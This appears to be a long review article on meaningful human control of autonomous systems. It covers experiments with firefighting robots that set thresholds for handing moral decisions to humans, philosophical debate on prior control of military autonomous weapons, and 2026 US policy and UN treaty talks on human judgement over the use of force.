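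The clearest result is that people overruled the more autonomous robot more often (F = 28.63, p < .0001). They also said they agreed with it less (F = 7.64, p < .01, effect size 0.33). The researchers call the two agreement hypotheses partly confirmed because the effects were more general than predicted. Agreement was lower with the more autonomous robot regardless of what it explained, and it was also lower when either robot explained consequences.

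Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot (F = 9.32, p < .005), though they trusted both, with average scores of 5.8 and 5.4 out of 7. Involving people more did not significantly change the number of victims rescued. But the simulation limited the harm a bad decision could do, because firefighters always turned back when a participant sent them into conditions that were too dangerous.

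### How much control people had

Verhagen and colleagues measured meaningful human control with five scores: how well participants felt they could manage the task, how much they knew about the situation, how well they understood the robot, how appropriately they intervened, and how responsible they felt. The first score came from a questionnaire based on the one in the triage interviews. The researchers used the lowest of the five as the overall score, reasoning that a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for failing to understand the robot.

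On a scale from 0 to 100, participants averaged 50.6 with the less autonomous robot and 46.9 with the more autonomous one (F = 4.98, p < .05). The scoring may have created part of this small difference. A participant who never pressed a button would have had a perfect score for appropriate intervention with the less autonomous robot, because accepting every allocation counted as correct, but would have lost points with the more autonomous robot for every decision from 4.2 to 5.0 that they failed to take back. Intervention was the weakest of the five scores in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and only 1% with the less autonomous one.

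One possible defence of this scoring is that a robot that needs less correction is easier to control. On that defence, the result partly follows from treating 4.2 as the correct threshold, and someone who thought 5.0 was correct would have scored the same behaviour differently.

The paper also concludes that people prefer more involvement to greater robot autonomy. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one gave humans 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so the participants' behaviour in the experiment is better evidence than their stated preferences.

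### Explaining what could happen

Participants who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robot than those who saw the basic message or the chart. Across individual decisions, the type of explanation had a statistically significant but weak association with whether people intervened (χ²(4) = 27.90, p < .0001; Cramér's V = 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). This test treats each decision as independent, although every participant made many of them. The comparison between participants is more reliable, and it also showed less agreement when the robots explained consequences (F = 3.81, p < .05).

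With the more autonomous robot, participants who saw consequences took back decisions more often once the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the rate stayed flat in the other two groups. The explanation therefore seems to have directed people's attention to the serious cases. A general distrust of the robot would have led them to take back minor decisions as well.

The researchers interviewed 22 participants about their reasons. Five of those who had seen consequences mentioned human control and responsibility, and one said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." Four who had seen the chart gave similar reasons, but nobody with the basic message did. One of these participants had not understood how the robot calculated sensitivity, and judged each situation independently. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people are more likely to take responsibility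 when they can see what might happen.

Explanations still did not raise the overall control score. People who saw consequences intervened more appropriately, but they more often scored lowest on managing the task. The robot put its explanation in the message, which may have made it harder to ignore than the explanations the health professionals skipped during triage. Reading and acting on it still took effort.

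Three student projects at Delft University of Technology tried other explanations in a similar simulation. Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added a contrastive explanation, which shows the smallest change in the situation that would have led the robot to allocate the decision differently. Among 40 participants, this raised capacity trust from 5.38 to 5.82 out of 7 (p = .029). People overruled 1.6% of the robot's decisions with the new explanation and 6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .092). Wu suggests that the lower rate may reflect better understanding, but it could equally mean that people checked the robot less carefully. The experiment did not establish whether the decisions they left alone were safe.

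In *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, Ibanez (2024) gave 40 participants either constant explanations or ones that became less detailed as they gained experience, and found no significant difference in trust or supervision. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrila found high trust and little disagreement, and suggested that too much visual information may have reduced the effect of the explanations. The 2025 experiment remains the best evidence that the content of an explanation can change who decides.

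### The threshold is a moral decision

Setting the threshold has moral consequences, because whoever sets it decides in advance which people's cases a human will consider. If the temperature is below the safety threshold, the predicted sensitivity of a rescue can never exceed 6.47 − 1.91 = 4.56, which is below the more autonomous robot's threshold of 5.0 for involving a human. That robot would therefore always decide for itself whether to send a firefighter into such a building, even if the building were about to collapse.

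The equation for choosing between searching and firefighting also gives an odd result when the robot does not know how many people are inside. The prediction is then at most 4.80, so the more autonomous robot makes the decision itself, whereas if several people are inside, the prediction is always above 5.0 and both robots ask the human. A fire chief who would accept a threshold of 5.0 might refuse a rule that lets the robot stop searching because it does not know whether anyone is there. Before the robot enters a building, the people who approve a threshold should see the cases it covers, described in ordinary language.

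The team's earlier paper, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), proposed giving all moral decisions to the human and only non-moral ones to the robot. The 2025 robots also make moral decisions whose predicted sensitivity is low enough. This is more practical, since almost every decision in a burning building affects someone's safety, but it makes the threshold far more important.

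Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective answer to when a human should decide. They defend 4.2 because it is based on human judgements, and note that people who saw consequences began to intervene more at about the same point. They also say that a different value would probably have changed their results little, because they used 4.2 only to score participants' interventions. In a real fire, however, the threshold would determine who decides. The survey also measured how comfortable people felt about the robot deciding, not whether they consented to it. The people trapped inside and the firefighters whom the robot might send in have not agreed to a threshold based on the average comfort level of 54 survey participants.

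### Decisions that nobody takes back

The human's power to overrule the robot is supposed to catch its mistakes. The 2024 paper describes what can happen when the robot keeps a decision that is in fact morally sensitive. If the human takes it back, this is a *hit*, and if the human does nothing, it is a *miss*. Taking back a decision that is not sensitive is a *false alarm*. The share of sensitive decisions that the human catches is then

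hit rate = hits / (hits + misses).

In the 2025 experiment, the more autonomous robot kept decisions with a predicted sensitivity from 4.2 to 5.0, although by the researchers' own standard these should have gone to the human. Participants took back only 27% of them on average, but people differed greatly in how often they stepped in (the standard deviation was 30 percentage points).

These should have been easy to catch, because the robot displayed a high number next to each one. A decision that the robot rates 2 but people would rate 5 is harder to notice. The low number gives the supervisor a reason not to check it, and the robot will make the decision itself whether its threshold is 3.5 or 5.0. The experiment's only measure of sensitivity was the robot's own prediction, so there was no way to count these misses.

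Such errors are likely when the equation omits an important factor. In the simulation, when the temperature was above the safety threshold, firefighters could enter safely only if the robot had already put out a large fire with a smoke plume. The rescue equation does not include smoke plumes, so it gives the same prediction whether or not it is safe to enter.

For the 2024 paper, five experts on meaningful human control discussed how to judge misses. Verhagen (2026) reports in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that all five thought misses caused by overload showed a lack of meaningful control. One said an overloaded operator has more responsibility than capacity, which breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The experts also wanted to know why an operator had failed to notice a moral decision. One asked whether responsibility should pass to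 the designer if the operator had no means of noticing.

Two experts considered false alarms much less important than misses. This is reasonable if the human has time to spare, but in a fire, a supervisor dealing with a harmless decision may miss a serious one. The 2025 scoring did count unnecessary interventions as mistakes.

### What an average rating hides

A regression predicts an average, which can hide disagreement between participants. If everyone rated one decision 3, while half of the participants rated another 0 and half rated it 6, both would average 3. Even the less autonomous robot would then keep both decisions, although half of the participants would consider the second extremely sensitive. The 2025 paper doesn't report how much participants disagreed or how well the equations fitted their ratings, so readers can't tell from it how common such cases are.

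A robot could account for disagreement by handing a human any decision that, say, a fifth of people would rate above the threshold. This would protect minority views better than an average does, but it would interrupt the human more often. It would also require enough ratings of each situation to estimate the disagreement. Answers from 54 people about two versions of each decision are not enough for that.

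The same problem affects the threshold. Participants were neutral on average at 4.2, but some may have been uncomfortable with the robot deciding at 2, and others content to let it decide at 6. A brigade that adopts 4.2 as its threshold overrules the first group without knowing how large it is.

### More human involvement

Verhagen and colleagues recommend giving people more of the decisions and having the robot explain the possible consequences. Both would help with the decisions just above 4.2 that participants left with the robot. But involving people more also gives them more to do. Managing the task was the weakest of the five scores in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot, compared with 12% for the more autonomous one. The researchers expect training to help, and doubt that people would want to make almost every decision.

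Neither recommendation would reliably catch a decision that the robot wrongly classes as trivial. After each fire, a brigade could check for such errors by asking firefighters to rate how serious a sample of the decisions the robot kept were, without showing them its predictions. If they rated many of those decisions as serious, the brigade would know that the equation was missing something. This would come too late for the people in that fire, but the brigade could correct the robot before the next one.

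The researchers also recognise that they tested simplified robots on participants recruited from their university and personal contacts, 68 of whom were under 35. Professional firefighters might notice more of the robot's mistakes, or be busier and notice fewer. The equations apply only to these four decisions, but researchers in other fields could use the same method to produce their own equations. Nobody has yet compared this arrangement with one in which the human allocates every decision, which Verhagen and colleagues consider an important next step.

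The real Rotterdam robot does not yet make such decisions. According to Verhagen, one operator still steers it remotely. Verhagen's thesis describes a more independent physical robot that suggests where to search next, explains its suggestions and drives there by itself, while the human helps to choose destinations and identify objects. Four laypeople who worked with it liked it, as did a firefighting expert who watched videos of it. But 26 laypeople who saw only videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, awareness of the situation and ease of use. Verhagen concludes that laypeople's ratings of videos are a poor substitute for watching people work with a robot. This is also a reason to be cautious about the firefighting equations, which are based on people's answers to written descriptions of fires.

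## Decisions taken before a military mission

People set the firefighting robot's threshold in advance, but a supervisor could still take decisions back. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, by van Diggelen and colleagues, gives four reasons why nobody can do so on some military missions. The radio link may fail because the machine is underwater or the enemy is jamming it. The mission may require radio silence. A missile or cyberattack may arrive too fast for a human to respond, or there may be too many machines to supervise. Any human control then has to come from decisions made before the mission, and philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such decisions are enough.

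### Carrying out a decision or making one

In their 2023 chapter on military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues hold that humans must make every moral decision and that machines may only carry them out. Their torpedo, mine and unmanned vessel leave more and more undecided:

| Weapon | What people settle before launch | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | Which ship to hit | How to steer towards it |
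| Acoustic mine | Which sound signature sets it off | Which ship with that signature comes past, when, and who is on board |
| Threat-classifying vessel | That it should neutralise threats | All of this, and what counts as a threat |

If a warship carrying survivors from a wreck passes the mine a week after people laid it, and the ship has the right signature, the mine still explodes. It follows the rule people set, but nobody has judged this particular case. With the unmanned vessel, even applying the rule takes judgement. A fishing boat that keeps approaching and does not answer radio calls may be hostile or may have a broken radio, and classifying it as a threat largely settles whether to attack it.

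Van Diggelen and colleagues also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would exclude the mine, because its sensor helps determine which ship blows up. But they leave the boundary to expert judgement, so they can hardly mean it literally. A more workable version is that people must settle beforehand whatever is morally important in the machine's choices. This requires the planner to know in advance what will be morally important.

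### A drone that may not fly low over civilians

Suppose a surveillance drone searching at low altitude comes across civilians. Staying low makes the search more thorough but intrudes more on the civilians' privacy. With prior control, planners separate the moral part of the task from the rest. Before launch, a human forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone searches within that limit.

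The drone still has to recognise civilians, though. If it mistakes farmers for soldiers, it will fly low over them while apparently obeying the ban. Under this pattern, the machine's share of the work counts as morally neutral, but the ban protects civilians only when the machine classifies them correctly in flight.

In a second pattern, several people make the prior decisions in sequence. A commander might forbid low flight over civilians, a mission planner might mark the villages on a map, and a briefing officer might add that one of them has a market that day. Each can use newer information than the person before, but responsibility becomes harder to assign. The planner may leave the check for markets to the briefing officer, who assumes the planner has already done it. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages in the chain from the political decision to go to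 war to the execution of an attack.

A third pattern combines prior control with a last check, in which a human decides again just before the machine acts. The drone's planner might allow low flight along a certain road, and an officer would look at the live video before the drone descended. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that this may protect drone pilots from the distress many suffer after killing at long range. They offer no evidence for this, and in the triage experiment people reported the lowest moral load when the agent decided everything. A last check also needs a working link and enough time, and planners often turn to prior control because they lack one of these.

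### What a planner has to foresee

Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term *anticipatory awareness* for the ability to imagine the situations a machine may encounter, including their moral features and how the machine will behave in them. In their example, a planner at a base sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, on a route that avoids sacred buildings. The planner controlled the flight if the village is as they imagined it, but may have lost control if the drone passes over a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, even though it followed its route exactly.

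Two planners could prepare equally well, yet only one of them would have had control, because a death in the village in the other's plan had brought mourners there. It would be unfair to blame the unlucky planner, but nobody would have made a decision about the mourners.

A time limit reduces how much a planner has to foresee. The Harpy is a flying munition that circles for up to two hours, searching for a radar with a signature its user has specified, and attacks it without further human involvement. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, its designers limited the time so that users need to predict only two hours ahead, and did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities. If, hypothetically, there is a 5% chance in any given hour that civilians will come close to the radar, the chance of this happening at least once is about 10% over two hours (1 − 0.95²) and about 71% over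 a day (1 − 0.95²⁴).

When planners cannot specify a machine's actions in advance, they can give it a goal and let it work out how to reach it. A car's navigation system works this way, and drivers can predict it well enough because they know what roads are like and know that it follows traffic rules. The microdrones in the fictional film *Slaughterbots* (2017) also receive a goal, which is to kill the person in a photograph. To control one, an operator would need to know what it does when the target is standing in a crowd, resembles somebody else or has a partly hidden face. Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that any operator could know this. Trusting the manufacturer would not help, because it is too far from the event to have made the moral decision.

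The Harpy and the microdrone both get a description of a target and search for a match, although in one classification the Harpy has detailed instructions and the microdrone has a loose goal. The weapons differ mainly in that the Harpy targets radars, which have distinctive signatures and, outside cities, fewer bystanders nearby. A user can therefore foresee more of what the Harpy will do.

### Keeping a weapon in its setting

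Goalkeeper, an anti-missile naval gun made by the defence company Thales, can fire autonomously. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use this mode only against fast incoming missiles on open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. These conditions form a narrow moral operational design domain, the circumstances in which using a system is morally acceptable.

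A ship's crew makes the moral decision when it switches the gun to automatic mode, and the gun then detects the incoming missile and fires. On the open sea, there is very little of moral importance for the gun to get wrong, because the missile has no one on board and few people are underneath it. In a harbour, debris could fall on a town. Human control therefore depends on someone noticing that the ship has left the open sea.

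Van Diggelen and colleagues would treat armed ground robots similarly, allowing them on open battlefields and banning them in cities. They prefer this to a complete ban, which they think could be immoral if soldiers had to face fire that a robot could have faced instead. The boundary would be harder to maintain on land, because refugees can cross an open battlefield at any time.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

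For the Dutch Ministry of Defence, van Diggelen and colleagues studied how soldiers might work with a type of unarmed, dog-shaped robot that the researchers expected to exist in about eight years. They invented a United Nations mission to a country called Maresland, where an explosion has damaged a block of flats. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake.

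Some of the soldiers said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit communication and suggested relying more on prior control. Soldiers also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, so the researchers added requirements to keep them aware of its location and activities.

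Controlling robots through decisions made before a mission reduces the number of messages soldiers receive during it, but also leaves them knowing less about a robot in the next building. A map of each robot's position might keep soldiers informed without adding messages, but it would not show whether a robot had just filmed a family in their bedroom.

In the workshop, the soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan. The researchers responded by preparing detailed what-if scenarios, with instructions for each. The soldiers also wanted robots to have only a supporting role and considered human judgement essential for triage. The trial was an early design exercise that did not compare team patterns or measure how well anyone controlled the robots, so it cannot establish whether prior control would give these eight soldiers what they wanted. The health professionals in the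 triage interviews had stated their values beforehand but did not feel in control at all.

### Signing for a machine in advance

Patients can sign an advance care directive, which specifies the treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a military equivalent, the *advance control directive*. It would govern an autonomous system during a specified period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. Devitt intends the directive for systems that act too fast for humans, systems that act so slowly that humans stop paying attention, and systems that operate in large numbers.

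The commander first plans the mission with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation and operations. A simulation can slow down a cyber defence or speed up a long undersea patrol so people can examine each decision at a human pace. The commander then signs a document that describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, and the missions and limits the commander authorises. It also records the relevant law and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. Another part separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. The rest covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review.

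Whoever signs needs to know the machine thoroughly. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility. The signature would give investigators a starting point in the 24-stage chain.

The directive also has to cover failures to act. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it is near a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens and can help only by revealing its position. If the commander never considered this situation, the vessel will probably sail past, and Devitt holds that commanders are responsible for omissions too.

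Devitt cites evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations go deep enough to cover what may happen. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict what a machine does and it cannot change its mind about the agreement. She also argues that a patient's directive is more valid after repeated discussions with experts than after a single conversation. Similarly, in her view, a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not freely authorised what follows.

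Devitt recognises that the analogy is imperfect because a commander may be in no physical danger. She replies that commanders still risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Two other differences are larger. Commanders, unlike patients, decide what happens to other people's bodies, and those people have not agreed to it. A patient's directive is also read by a doctor or relative, who may realise that the patient never had this situation in mind, and a machine that cannot depart from its directive does not offer that protection.

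It is less clear when a control directive lapses. Devitt's list of contents has no separate expiry clause. The directive applies for its specified period out of contact, after which the machine gives the commander its records and the planners can use them for the next directive. If the commander signed on the basis of misleading information, the directive was of doubtful validity from the start. During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, but the list includes no explicit rule for a situation that matches none of them. An invented clause for the village drone could supply one:

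> This directive lapses two hours after launch, or earlier if the drone detects a gathering of more than 20 people that is not marked on its map. The drone must then climb to 500 metres and return to base.

This clause would spare the mourners, but only because its author thought of gatherings.

Devitt offers the directive as a research proposal. She does not recommend any particular use of autonomous weapons, and Australia, her case study, has not committed to the idea.

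### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Wood (2026) argues that off-the-loop weapons, which select and attack targets while nobody can intervene, can still be under meaningful human control if they extend the will of the people who use them.

Wood's main example is an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C). It turns the heating on and off on its own, yet the person who set it controls the temperature. He then imagines a more autonomous thermostat that learns from sensors how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The owner could change the setting only early that morning, and forgot to. Wood holds that the thermostat was under meaningful human control throughout and that the owner failed in a moral duty.

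Wood uses the example against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who argued that autonomous weapons would fail their tracking condition. He replies that a thermostat doesn't track moral reasons either, and that international law does not require weapons to do so. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together. If the thermostat's owner had remembered the colleague and changed the setting, the whole arrangement would have responded to a moral reason.

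A commander has many ways to make a weapon's effects match her intentions more closely. She can choose one with limited power or range, since a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building and a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but perhaps not from a bulldozer. The commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are asleep and tanks may still be moving. She can also require several sensors to agree before it fires.

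Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set a weapon's rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks it is enough for humans to be in the policy loop, provided they understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He compares a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier took a risk but did not lose control of the grenade.

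Wood contrasts these *will-extending* systems with *will-offloading* ones, to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is software that recommends targets. A human approves every strike, but hears the machine's recommendation first and may come to trust it more than their own judgement. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this, but where they don't, a person in the loop may have less control than a commander who planned carefully and then lost contact. The health professionals who deferred to the triage agent's advice are an example.

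The same thing can happen before launch if planning software proposes the area, the hour and the sensor settings, and a tired commander accepts them all in a minute. The weapon would then follow the software's plan, and the commander's prior control would be nominal. Devitt raises a similar concern about serious decisions becoming a box-ticking exercise. A system can extend a person's will or replace it, depending on how that person uses it, so an organisation cannot tell which by inspecting the weapon alone.

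### When circumstances change after launch

A careful plan can become outdated. Devitt cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

Enemies also change the circumstances on purpose. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that enemies may use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals. An enemy that learns a drone never flies low over civilians has a reason to stay close to them. Enemies can deceive sensors too. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95% confidence.

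Wood replies that this is true of every weapon. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, and nobody concludes that the shooter had no control over the rifle. He accepts that more distance in space or time requires more precautions, but denies that distance by itself removes control.

Wood is right that there is no sharp line, but the difference in degree is very large. A shooter who can see that a street is empty knows nearly everything that matters about the next second, but a commander who launched a weapon yesterday does not. Wood's own standard leads to the same conclusion, because it requires users to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, and at some point after launch they no longer can. He also assumes that weapons do not learn during a mission, because if they did, people would no longer have ultimate control over the program.

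### Judging the particular case

A rule written before a mission covers general types of cases, so it may not suit the particular situation of the people it affects, even if nothing changes after launch. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch's demand that humans control individual attacks as well as overall operations, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's objection that autonomous weapons cannot adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings.

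Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers do not know whether there are families inside. They can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between the soldiers and any civilians. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but van Diggelen and colleagues find that these principles give little guidance here. Someone writing a rule the day before would have to decide how to divide the danger for every building with fighters on the roof.

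Wood argues that requiring human control over individual attacks amounts to a ban. The requirement would rule out defensive anti-missile systems, which he finds unobjectionable, and perhaps even ordinary weapons that send several warheads at separate targets. He adds that an "attack" in international law can be a larger operation than a single strike. In his view, machines never decide anything, so the moral judgement remains with the person who planned the operation.

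The anti-missile example shows that some attacks need no human judgement at the time, because the setting removes the hard cases. Nobody can remove them for an apartment building in a war zone, and even an attack on tanks may involve one. Wood imagines a commander who sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. Suppose the weapon finds a tank with its engine still running and its crew climbing out with their hands raised. It would fire, because the radar, sound and vibrations all match those of an armoured vehicle.

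Wood could answer that the commander should have considered that the crew might surrender, and that launching the weapon may have been wrong even though she controlled it. He says explicitly that control does not make a weapon permissible to use. This would make the commander blameworthy, but it wouldn't help the crew. Devitt would reply that people reason better before a mission than under fire, and that a careful planner might well forbid attacks on anyone who is surrendering. But this weapon has no camera, so it couldn't recognise raised hands and couldn't obey that order.

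## Rules on who decides to use force

The way rules describe a commander's share of the decision partly determines whether she may send out a weapon that would fire on a surrendering tank crew. Article 36's proposal would require her to control each individual attack and have adequate information about the target and its surroundings. She would not meet this requirement by sending a weapon to destroy whatever tanks it finds in a grid square, because she would not know which tanks it would attack or whether their crews were surrendering.

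Governments have mostly preferred looser wording. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a United Nations expert group has worked on drafts that call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under either phrase, one could argue that a commander exercised all the required judgment before launch.

### What "appropriate" requires

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not specify how much human judgement is appropriate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats consider this flexibility an advantage, because the right amount varies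 with the weapon, the mission and even between functions of the same weapon. A defensive system against drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling over a city.

The directive is more specific about testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces receive them.

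Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One group attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Another operates under human supervision to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and may not select people as targets. A third uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. A senior official can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The rule on human judgement still applies to these weapons.

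The Lieber Institute article interprets the rule as requiring commanders and operators to be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. That goes further than the directive's wording, because the directive's definition also includes weapons that nobody supervises. An officer could satisfy the rule by setting a search area in the morning or by approving every shot. The rule does not require anyone to be watching if something morally important happens after the search area is set, such as a funeral procession entering it.

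### An order to revise, and a quarrel over contracts

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, so the Pentagon may already have replaced the 2023 wording. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

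The Pentagon had already changed its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News, describes a revision approved in April without public disclosure. The revision describes a future shift from human-initiated actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be consistent with the revision, since the official was describing current practice and the revision's new chapter is about the future.

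AI companies have tried to set limits of their own. Early in 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", and its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day be needed for defence. More reliable models could therefore resolve his objection.

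A contract that bans autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon even if its own policy changed. A contract that refers to Pentagon policy sets only the limits that the policy sets, and a later revision could weaken them unless the contract fixes the version in force at signing. A contract that allows "any lawful use" does little to restrict autonomous weapons, because American policy already permits them.

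### What the UN talks agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had already disagreed about what the phrase means. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked them whether it allowed people to exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The phrase does not specify whether human control must be direct or can be indirect.

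A later draft was more concrete. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, it included four measures:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use of the weapon is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the weapon's scale, targets, duration, area and number of attacks;
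- a guarantee that only a human can change its targets or mission;
- a means of deactivating or neutralising it.

The limits on area and duration are prior control. Deactivation allows real-time control, but only if someone is watching and the radio works.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version omits ethical considerations, weapon design and development, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It is hard to see how a person's judgement before launch can amount to control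 if the weapon's behaviour is not predictable.

The adopted text also covers only international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 had objected to an earlier emphasis on this law, arguing that human control matters just as much for complying with human rights law. The omission of human rights law would matter if police acquired such weapons.

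The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that officers who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation they have identified have chosen the targets themselves. If they specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon determines which ones to attack, it counts as autonomous. The weapon searching the grid square would therefore fall under the rules.

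Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control. Turkey also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. A government that reads the text this way could treat a plan signed before launch as sufficient.

### The November conference

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Decisions under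 the convention need every state's consent, unlike General Assembly resolutions.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the treaty negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on *Guardian* coverage, adds that Russia drew out the talks and lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

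The United States objects even to the words "human control". In March its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations considered too weak to protect civilians, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. American diplomats argue that the laws of war already require human judgement wherever it matters, that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders remain accountable anyway. Critics of autonomous weapons dispute the last argument, since a commander can be accountable on paper for an attack she could not have foreseen.

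Other powers have endorsed human control in general terms. In 2018 Russia said it did not doubt the need for it, and Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Such statements can restrict little if a government defines autonomy narrowly. British doctrine called a machine autonomous only if it understood "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon does. China said in 2018 that meaningful human control was too general a concept. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on weapons that fit this description would still allow most autonomous weapons.

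The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additional rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons may fail to recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it becomes a civilian object again when it returns to its normal route, and a weapon with old instructions might still attack it.

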